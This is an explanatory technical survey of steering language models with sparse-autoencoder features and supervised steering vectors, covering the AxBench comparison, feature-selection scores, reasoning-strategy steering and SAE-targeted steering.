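# Steering language models by combining sparse-autoencoder features with supervised steering vectors

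## What gap between dictionary features and supervised steering vectors are hybrid methods meant to close?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each token (a word or piece of a word), without changing its weights or prompt. In the most common form, a researcher chooses a steering vector, which is a direction in activation space that corresponds to some behaviour or topic, and adds it to the activations at one layer while the model generates text.

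Some researchers compute steering vectors from texts labelled by whether they show the wanted behaviour. Others take them from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns, without labels, to approximate activations as sums of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Vectors from labelled texts target the behaviour but tend to also capture unwanted differences between the two sets of texts. Dictionary features are easier to interpret individually, but they steered worse in the first large comparison. Hybrid methods use both labels and a dictionary, and aim to target the behaviour without including the unwanted differences.

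### The residual stream and steering strength

Most of this work intervenes on the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of the term. A transformer turns each token into a vector, passes it through a stack of layers, and converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Each layer reads the vector through a linear projection, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The residual stream is therefore the running sum of the token's original embedding and the output of every layer so far. The stream itself does no processing, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

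This additive structure is what makes steering easy. A vector added at one layer becomes one more term in the sum, and later layers take it as input along with everything else. If $h$ is the activation at that layer and $v$ a steering vector of length one, the intervention is

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Conventions for setting it differ. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scale it to the length of each token's own activation; other researchers scale it to the largest response that the direction gives on ordinary text. Too small a strength changes nothing visible. Too large a strength pushes activations away from the values that later layers normally receive, and the text loses its thread or its grammar. A steering vector thus has no single effect to report, only a trade-off between more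 of the behaviour and worse text, and a fair comparison has to tune the strength for each method.

### Vectors from labelled examples

The simplest supervised recipe needs one pair of prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it under the name Activation Addition: run two contrasting prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages that difference over many pairs and adds the result at every token that the model generates. Without pairing, the same idea gives the mean-difference vector, which papers also call DiffMean or difference-in-means:

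$$v_{\text{MD}} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h .$$

Here $H^+$ holds activations from examples with the behaviour and $H^-$ activations from examples without it.

In an ideal case the recipe is exact. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers contrasting pairs whose activations differ by one constant vector $v^*$ and nothing else; averaging the differences then returns $v^*$. Real examples rarely oblige. Suppose that a text about cooking shifts the activation by a vector $u$, and that cooking turns up in a share $p^+$ of the positive examples and a share $p^-$ of the negative ones. The mean difference is then

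$$v_{\text{MD}} = v^* + (p^+ - p^-)\,u ,$$

and steering with it pushes the model towards the behaviour and towards cooking at once. Collecting more examples of the same kind does not help. Random variation averages out as the sets grow, but a systematic difference in topic, style, length or format remains, because the formula has no means of telling it apart from the behaviour.

Xenos and colleagues measured how much harm this can do by planting such a difference. For ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text from 0 to 2, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size in which about 90 percent of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. They steered with a variant of the mean-difference vector, which subtracts the average over all concepts from the target concept's average. Its score fell from 0.565 on the natural mix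 to 0.306 on the skewed data, where the cosine similarity between the vector and the planted topic direction reached 0.849 (1 would mean the same direction). Removing the topic direction by hand raised the score to 0.583. The skew was deliberately severe, so the experiment establishes the mechanism but gives little evidence of how large the problem is in ordinary data.

But ordinary data do contain confounds of this sort. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes one in a test of logical inference. The models succeeded on contradictory sentence pairs almost exactly when they output the word "contradiction", and failed when they output "entailment". A vector built from successes and failures therefore mostly captured the difference between the two answer words, and it could override the label without affecting the inference. Balancing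 the examples may not be enough to fix this. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomised how the answer options appeared when extracting its vectors, but the effect of steering still varied with how a test question presented its options. For some datasets, this explained a large part of the variation between examples.

### Features from a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is trained without a target behaviour. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) motivates the method with two hypotheses. The first is that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The second is that models fit in more of these directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. If both hold, an activation should break down into a few directions from a very large set, and a network can learn that set from activations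 alone.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the two halves of the network as

$$z(x) = \sigma(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}(z) = z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder takes an activation $x$ and returns the sparse code $z$, a list with one number for each dictionary feature. The function $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero, so most of the list is empty. The decoder multiplies each active feature's number by that feature's decoder direction, a row $d_f$ of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds everything up to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

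$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where $S(z)$ is a penalty on using many features. Templeton and colleagues penalise the sum of the feature activations, each weighted by the length of its decoder direction; Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, penalises the number of active features. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Nothing in the loss refers to human concepts or to steering. If a feature turns out to match a concept, or to change the model's output in a useful way, that is a by-product of reconstructing activations cheaply.

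The dictionary also fails to reproduce part of the activation. This reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is often large. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. These explained at least 65 percent of the variance, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements for public dictionaries on Wikipedia text. Three Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 6 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 left between 12 and 23 percent of the variance unexplained, and six from Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1, left between 32 and 42 percent.

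There are two usual ways to steer with a single feature. One is to treat its decoder direction as a steering vector and add it, $h' = h + \alpha d_f$. The other is clamping, which works on the sparse code. The procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen follow has these steps:

1. Encode the activation $x$, decode it again, and store the reconstruction error $e$.
2. Replace the chosen feature's activation $z_f$ with a fixed value $\alpha$, leaving the rest of the code alone.
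3. Decode the edited code, add $e$ back, and pass the result to the next layer.

Because the decoder is linear, all the unedited features cancel out, and the three steps reduce to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f .$$

Clamping a feature with the error restored therefore also adds the feature's decoder direction, by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. Where the feature was inactive, clamping it and adding its direction do the same thing. If the error isn't restored, the model loses the part of every activation passing through the dictionary that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, even where the clamp changes nothing. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) nevertheless treats restoring the error as optional.

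In the best-known demonstration, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to ten times its maximum observed activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When they clamped a feature for errors in code to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a program that had no bug. Both demonstrated that features have the effects their descriptions suggest. Templeton and colleagues noted that supervised steering vectors start from a behaviour chosen in advance while their features do not, and that they had not rigorously compared the two.

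### AxBench

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AxBench*, testing both kinds of vector on the same concepts alongside prompting and finetuning. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and intervened on the residual stream at two layers of each. For each of these four sites, they sampled 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features. Language models had written most of those descriptions. A typical concept is "references to rental services and associated equipment".

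The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the positive responses, with an instruction to include the concept. The Gemma model itself wrote the negative responses without such an instruction, and the same negatives served for all concepts. Generating the data cost less than a cent per concept. But different models wrote the two sets, and the positive prompts match the concept's genre (text, code or mathematics) while the negative prompts mix all three. A mean-difference vector computed from these data probably captures some of these differences in addition to the concept.

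To test a vector, Wu and colleagues drew ten general instructions, such as a request to explain natural selection, and let the steered model answer each one at 14 strengths. They chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. A judge model, again gpt-4o-mini, rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether the concept is present, whether the answer relates to the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean,

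$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. Perfect fluency and relevance with no trace of the concept score nothing, and neither does an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question. The measure therefore rewards control and penalises damage in one number, which is what a test of precise steering needs, although the average alone does not reveal which of the two went wrong.

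LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a lightweight form of finetuning that trains small additions to the weight matrices. ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses gradient descent to learn a single direction that both detects the concept and, when added, makes the positive responses more probable. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and that prompt went before the instruction.

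| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean score | Win rate against SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
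| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | – |

Mean-difference vectors score 0.074 points higher than SAE features on average on the two-point scale, a 45 percent advantage. Most of this lead comes from the earlier layer of each model, where it is 0.120 and 0.131, compared with 0.027 and 0.018 at the later layers. The mean-difference vector scores higher in somewhat less than 60 percent of concept-by-concept comparisons.

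Prompting scores 0.655 points higher than mean-difference vectors and 0.729 points higher than SAE features. A hybrid that only matched mean-difference vectors, the better of the two, would score little more than a quarter as high as prompting. ReFT-r1 is a more informative target for a hybrid because it also adds one direction at one layer and learns from the same labelled examples, yet scores more than twice as high as the mean difference.

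Labels alone did not guarantee a good steering vector. Wu and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a classifier, to separate positive from negative activations, and steering with its direction scored 0.098. A steering vector trained only to make the positive responses likelier scored 0.026. Both scored below the unsupervised features. Labels also did not improve steering when Wu and colleagues used them to select features. For each concept, they picked the feature whose activation best separated the positive from the negative training examples, rather than relying on the published descriptions. This raised the area under the ROC curve for detecting concepts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score slipped from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that reliably responds to a concept in text does not necessarily produce that concept when amplified.

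The low score for features may be partly due to the set-up. Wu and colleagues steered by adding decoder directions; when they clamped features instead, the average dropped to 0.088. The two operations are equivalent where a feature is inactive, so such a large difference presumably comes from tokens where the feature was already active or from implementation details. They also acknowledged that automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss broader abstractions, so a feature can fail the test because its description is wrong. Later re-runs with better-chosen features, including one by Jørgensen and Hansen, report considerably higher scores. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, from November 2026, still uses the mean-difference method, on the grounds that steering with autoencoders is harder to evaluate and has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings.

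### What a combination could add

Wu and colleagues remarked that supervised directions and sparse autoencoders could complement each other, and simple algebra shows how. Each activation is the sum of its active features' decoder directions, a constant and a reconstruction error. Averaging over the two sets of examples and subtracting gives

$$v_{\text{MD}} = \sum_f \left(\bar{z}_f^{+} - \bar{z}_f^{-}\right) d_f + \left(\bar{e}^{+} - \bar{e}^{-}\right),$$

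where the bars denote averages over the positive and negative examples. The labels fix what the whole vector is for, and the dictionary breaks it into parts that a person or a program can inspect. If cooking has crept into the positive examples, it should show up as a few food-related terms in the sum, which one can delete while keeping the rest. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) raises this hope for a vector meant to capture corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept changes to itself. The multiple-choice questions behind that vector are full of talk about AI, so it may also carry features for computer science and language modelling, and an interpretable breakdown might allow researchers to find and remove them.

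The algebra does not guarantee that this works. The dictionary must have learned separate features for the behaviour and for its confounds, which its training loss does not require. The behaviour must also lie mostly in the sum of features, because the final term, the difference in reconstruction errors, is opaque. Deleting that term may remove part of the behaviour, and keeping it may let the confounds back in.

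Hybrid methods can use labels at several stages. The least demanding use is to select features by comparing how active each one is on positive and negative examples, then steer with the selected features unchanged. A researcher can also build the steering vector from both labels and the dictionary, for instance by using the examples to set the weights of several features, or by searching for a vector that activates a chosen feature in the text the model then generates. A third option is to train the vector by gradient descent, as in ReFT-r1, but with the dictionary's features as the adjustable parameters. Finally, labels can guide the training of the dictionary itself, so that chosen features represent chosen concepts from the start. This takes the most resources and loses some of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, because someone has to know the concepts beforehand.

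Most teams use published dictionaries instead of training their own, and for a long time that meant the ones for Gemma and Llama. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), an audit of the tools practitioners use, works with Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1. In May, Alibaba's Qwen team added *Qwen-Scope* (2026), 14 groups of sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. It covers every layer of each model, including two sizes of mixture-of-experts model, with dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features and either 50 or 100 active per token. The Qwen team trained the dictionaries for six of the seven models on the base version, before instruction tuning. Anyone who steers the chat versions of those six has to assume that the features carry over, as Wu and colleagues did for the smaller Gemma model.

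## How much of the gap closes when ordinary dictionary features are chosen better?

The simplest way to combine supervision with a dictionary is to leave the dictionary unchanged and use evidence only to choose and name the features used for steering. AxBench relied on Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions. Several teams have instead chosen features by their effect on the output, or named them with human labels, and report scores two to three times as high. With these methods, single features on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 score close to ReFT-r1 and LoRA, but still well below prompting. However, some of the improvement comes from changes to the test, and some from leaving out concepts for which the dictionary has no good feature.

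### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure separately how closely a feature is tied to the text that activates it and how strongly it promotes related tokens when amplified. Both measures need a short list of tokens associated with each feature. To get it, they apply the logit lens, which treats the feature's decoder direction $d_f$ as if it were the model's final activation and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

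$$\ell(f) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_f).$$

Here LN is the model's last normalisation step, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ is the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the list $L_f$.

The input score compares this list with the text that activates the feature. Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in $L_f$:

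$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L_f\}|}{|T|}.$$

The output score requires an intervention:

1. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
2. Encode the activation at the feature's layer, raise the chosen feature by ten times the largest value in the sparse code, and decode the result.
3. Among the tokens in $L_f$, find the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token, and record its rank $r$ and probability $p$.
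4. Compute $P = (1 - r/|V|)\,p$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and subtract the value of $P$ without the intervention.

After a neutral prompt, the feature's tokens are already unlikely, so the subtraction hardly matters and a single forward pass is enough. The calculation takes about six seconds per feature. Because the vocabulary is very large, the rank factor is close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is in practice the probability of the most likely token on the list. An output score of 0.01 means that strongly amplifying the feature gives one of its tokens about a 1 percent chance of coming next. The calculation uses no labels, so a feature with a misleading description can pass as long as it promotes the tokens its decoder direction points to.

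Two features of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 illustrate the difference. A feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strongly amplifying it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount makes the model continue "She saw a" with a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features score high on both measures. In samples of 100 features per layer, features in the first half of the model typically had high input scores, while those in the last third typically had high output scores.

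Descriptions of the text that activates a feature often misstate what the feature does when amplified. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that runs its own experiments to describe both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 percent of the 215 features where both were reliable. For example, one feature responds to tourism but promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia.

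### The AxBench re-run

Arad and colleagues repeated AxBench's steering test on the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using 1,000 concept-feature pairs. They then dropped every pair whose feature had an output score below a threshold.

| Features or method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, re-run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
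| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

With the strictest filter, features score about three times as high as in AxBench. They outscore ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and reach 87 percent of its score at layer 20. But unfiltered features also score much higher than in AxBench, which accounts for three quarters of the increase seen with the strictest filter at layer 31 and 29 percent at layer 20.

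Arad and colleagues suggest that their different sample of instructions or an unstable judge may explain the difference. They also replaced AxBench's judge model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The order of averaging probably contributes too. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over the answers, whereas Arad and colleagues average each rating over the answers and then take the harmonic mean, which can never give a lower result. Suppose one answer is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the question, and another is fluent and relevant but lacks the concept. If each rating is either 2 or 0, AxBench's method gives the pair a score of 0 and the other method gives 1.2.

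The ReFT-r1 scores come from the original test, so the comparison favours the features. At layer 31, even the unfiltered features nearly match ReFT-r1. The re-run alone gives a better measure of what selection adds, and there it raises the features' scores by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. Most of the gain at layer 20 appears only at the strictest threshold, where the fewest concepts remain.

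### Naming features with human labels

Jørgensen and Hansen use labels both to choose features and to name them. Their labels are the tags that users attach to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. They treat each dictionary feature as a probe that predicts a tag for a post if the feature is active on more than a share $\tau$ of the post's tokens. For every combination of feature and tag, they then compute a calibrated F1 score:

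$$F_1^{c} = \max_{\tau}\, \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)} .$$

$TP$ counts correct predictions of the tag, $FP$ false predictions and $FN$ missed posts, while $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The weight $w$ makes scores comparable between common and rare tags by treating each tag as if it occurred on a share $\pi_0$ of posts. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1 percent of posts, a false prediction then counts about ten times as much as a missed post. Users often don't tag a topic they mention only in passing, so this weighting favours features that stay active through much of a post over those that react to a passing mention.

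The pipeline then discards tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and keeps the 50 best feature-tag pairs. Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma-2-9b-it with these features at layers 17 and 32, using Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 131,000 features. They had tuned the pipeline on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums serve as held-out tests.

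On several forums, the selected features score about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, though prompting still scores higher. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features, labelled with their Neuronpedia descriptions, and these scored about as poorly as in AxBench. So the test itself does not seem to have become much easier, unlike in the re-run by Arad and colleagues.

They tuned the steering strength separately for each pair, as AxBench had, although they describe this as a departure from it. They tested 20 strengths on 15 instructions, compared with AxBench's 14 strengths on five. Features differ in the strength they need. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, amplified features related to refusal and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. At layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2, this ranged from 2 to 10. At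 layer 36 of the larger one, 46 of 100 features did not produce that increase even at a strength of 20, although all had passed a check similar to the output score. Features whose decoder directions had close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need less strength.

Simpler labels also help. "Baseball" is easier to work into an answer, and easier to judge, than a typical Neuronpedia description, and the new labels also raised the prompting score. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this cannot explain the whole improvement. On the concept rating alone, the selected features score nearly as high as prompting, whereas the random Neuronpedia features do not. The selected features' remaining gap to prompting must then be mostly in relevance and fluency. The paper's examples fit this explanation. With an "alcohol" feature amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then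 warned against excessive drinking. With a "China" feature amplified, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in controlled damage and consider it more useful for research than for products.

The LoRA comparison is the weakest part of the result. The LoRA scores come from AxBench, for adapters trained on Neuronpedia concepts at layers 20 and 31. Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting improved with these simpler labels, so LoRA might well have improved too. Their method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the Llama Scope dictionaries.

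Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. Even without it, and with the original Neuronpedia descriptions as target concepts, the selected features steered better than random ones, so the pipeline finds better features as well as better names. This is surprising, because Wu and colleagues had gained nothing by choosing features according to their activation on labelled examples. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also gives reason to distrust such associations. When directions were chosen for their large association with a task, that association was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and the two had opposite signs in 21 to 50 percent of cases. Jørgensen and Hansen's results probably differ from those of Wu and colleagues because Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 strongest matches among all tags, while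 Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept.

### Interpretability as a guide

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable dictionaries also steer better. If so, researchers could simply choose the most interpretable one. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which other passages would activate it. They measured steering by running AxBench's test on 100 features from each dictionary.

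The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) between the dictionaries' interpretability and their steering performance was 0.298, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. In pairs without ties, the more interpretable dictionary was also better for steering about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, among the sparsest dictionaries and disappeared among those with more than 500 features active per token.

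Wang and colleagues then tried a selection rule that ignores meaning altogether. They amplify a feature after a neutral prompt and measure how much the model's confidence in its next token changes. With $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ as the $k$ highest next-token probabilities, the measure is

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{(i)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{unsteered}} .$$

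They use $k = 1$, so $\Delta C_k$ compares the log-probability of the most likely token before and after amplification. Features with a large change in either direction are the candidates for steering.

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

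These averages imply gains of 41, 37 and 13 percent over the output score. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.52 percent, presumably because they average differently. The absolute scores probably overstate what a user could expect. For each dictionary, they tried several small subsets, some with only one to five features from each end of the ranking, and kept the one that steered best. Using the same score to choose a subset and to report its performance favours lucky subsets.

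After selection, the correlation between interpretability and improvement in steering was −0.069, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not matter for the features that steer best. But they measured improvement as a percentage of each dictionary's original score, and more interpretable dictionaries tended to start higher, which left them less room for a large percentage gain. So the result shows only that interpretability does not predict how much a dictionary benefits from selection.

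Neither the output score nor the change in confidence measures side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses properties measured without intervention, such as the geometry of the decoder directions, to predict how consistent a feature's effect will be across contexts and how much it will disturb other features. Screening features with these predictions made steering cleaner in new contexts, but whether consistency or disturbance improved depended on the model.

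### Searching for features that control reasoning

Selection can also start from a behaviour that someone wants to control. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, looked for features that control five strategies in the written reasoning of two 8-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B. The strategies are restating the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying a result in another way, and exploring a hypothesis. Fang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on the last layer of each model and searched them in two stages:

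1. One of the researchers marked 50 passages for each strategy, which took three to four hours in total, and picked typical keywords from them, such as "earlier" and "previous" for backtracking. A feature stays in the search if at least two of its top ten logit-lens tokens are keywords with a sufficiently high score. This removes more than 99 percent of the features.
2. For each remaining feature, the model continues 50 partial solutions with and without steering, for 512 tokens each. GPT-4o judges whether the steered text shows more of the strategy, and the feature with the highest success rate wins.

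For each feature, Fang and colleagues lower the strength from 15 until the text stops repeating itself. The table gives the share of test cases in which at least two of three judge models rated the steered text as showing more of the strategy than the unsteered text. Shares are averaged over both models and all five strategies. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of science questions that were not used in the selection.

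| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the probability of the keywords directly | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Inserting an instruction into the reasoning | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Steering vector from contrasting examples | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Selected dictionary feature | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Single features beat both supervised steering vectors and a form of prompting here, which is rare. Fang and colleagues attribute the advantage over contrastive vectors to cleaner directions, since passages that show one strategy often contain others too. The search may also explain part of the advantage, because it chose each feature from many candidates by directly testing how well they steered, while the contrastive method produced only one vector per strategy.

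Selecting features by their output tokens worked better than selecting them by activation. Of the features that passed the keyword stage, 61 percent in the Llama model and 52 percent in Qwen3 successfully controlled a strategy. For an earlier method, which selects features that are more active on such keywords than on other words, the figures were 33 and 27 percent.

The success rate does not account for damage to the reasoning, but a further experiment is somewhat reassuring. Fang and colleagues let the models continue after a wrong answer and trained a small network to choose which feature to apply. On problems from the MATH500 benchmark, this corrected 33 percent of the Llama model's errors, compared with 22 percent for contrastive vectors and 21 percent for continuing without steering. The differences were smaller for Qwen3. Suppressing a strategy was less successful. Subtracting the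 verification feature throughout shortened the Llama model's reasoning by 14 percent, but accuracy fell from 46.7 to 43.3 percent.

### The coverage problem

Fang and colleagues fixed their five strategies in advance and had to find a feature for each. In AxBench, each concept is the description of one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the average. Removing difficult concepts can be enough to raise the average.

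The re-run by Arad and colleagues allows an estimate of how many concepts went missing. If a filter keeps a share $c$ of the concepts, with average score $m_{\text{kept}}$, and the average over all concepts is $m_{\text{all}}$, then

$$c \cdot m_{\text{kept}} \le m_{\text{all}},$$

because the dropped concepts cannot have negative scores. At layer 20, the strictest filter raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546, so it can have kept at most 54 percent of the concepts. At layer 31, the limit is 82 percent. Someone who wants to steer towards a concept picked at random from the original list gains nothing from the filter. If a dropped concept counts as zero, the average over the full list is at best unchanged.

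Liu and colleagues account for coverage when they test their agent as a filter. A language model reads the agent's findings on each feature and judges how suitable the feature is for steering. They then plot the average AxBench score of the retained concepts against the share retained, and compare the areas under the curves. They used 500 concepts at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2, where the average without a filter is 0.140. The area for the agent's filter is 23.2 percent larger than without a filter and 30.5 percent larger than for the output score. These figures imply that the area for the output score was about 6 percent smaller than without a filter. Filtering with the agent takes about 760,000 language-model tokens per feature, and its advantage too exists only when some concepts are left out.

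Liu and colleagues do not think this refutes the earlier result, because the model, the judge, the instructions and the rule for choosing strengths all differed. Arad and colleagues chose the strength that gave the most feature-related tokens relative to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. On the smaller Gemma 2, this rule reduced the unfiltered score from 0.140 to 0.105. Wang and colleagues found that the output score helped on the same model, but they used their own dictionaries at layer 12 and subsets chosen for their steering scores. The evidence that the output score helps is therefore stronger for the 9-billion-parameter model than for the smaller one.

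A filter is still useful to someone who has another method, because they can use a prompt or a supervised vector for any concept whose feature scores low. Replacing the rejected feature with a better one requires searching the dictionary for each concept, as Fang and colleagues did for their five strategies. Such a search can succeed only if the dictionary contains a single feature that produces the concept.

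## How can a steering vector be built to switch on a chosen dictionary feature?

SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), presented in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024), requires a dictionary feature that detects a concept, but amplifying that feature doesn't have to produce the concept. The method tries tens of thousands of steering vectors and records which features are active in the text the model then writes. It uses these records to construct a vector that should make a chosen feature active. A person picks the target feature, but nobody has to label examples, because the records replace the labels that other methods use. In a test on nine topics, these vectors clearly beat decoder directions. They also beat mean-difference vectors on average, though less consistently on the larger of two models.

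### Months that turn into years

The method starts from the observation that adding a feature's decoder direction may not produce text that activates the feature. One feature in layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 responds to a month's name when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". When Chalnev and colleagues steered with its decoder direction, the model wrote the digits of years. The month feature was not among the ten features whose activity rose most in the steered text. Eight of those ten concerned digits or the space before a number, and the other two had no clear meaning.

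This makes sense because the activation at "January" has to help predict the next token, and after "1st of January" the next token is often part of a year. Similarly, steering with a feature that responds to the word "say" makes a feature for "hello" more active. Chalnev and colleagues describe the month feature as a cherry-picked example, and not every feature behaves like this. For example, steering with a wedding feature mostly increased the activity of that feature and of another one for wedding invitations and venues.

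Unwanted effects also occur in a multimodal radiology model. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that steering with features changed X-ray reports in unintended ways more often than in the intended way. Some of these changes may be harmless, because when the original report was as vague as "No significant interval change", any more detailed report counted as a large off-target change.

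### Measuring the effect on the text

To find out what a steering vector does, Chalnev and colleagues compare steered and unsteered text in terms of dictionary features:

1. Let the model write 896 continuations of 32 tokens each with the steering vector added at layer 12, and collect unsteered continuations for comparison.
2. Run the finished texts back through the model up to layer 12, and encode the activation at every token with the sparse autoencoder.
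3. Average each feature's activation over all tokens and texts in each set, and subtract the unsteered average from the steered one.

In the notation used for sparse codes above, the result is

$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[z],$$

a list with one number for each of the dictionary's 16,384 features. Re-encoding the finished text is essential. While the model is being steered, its activations at layer 12 contain the added vector, so the month feature would look very active even as the model writes years. The finished text contains only what the model wrote.

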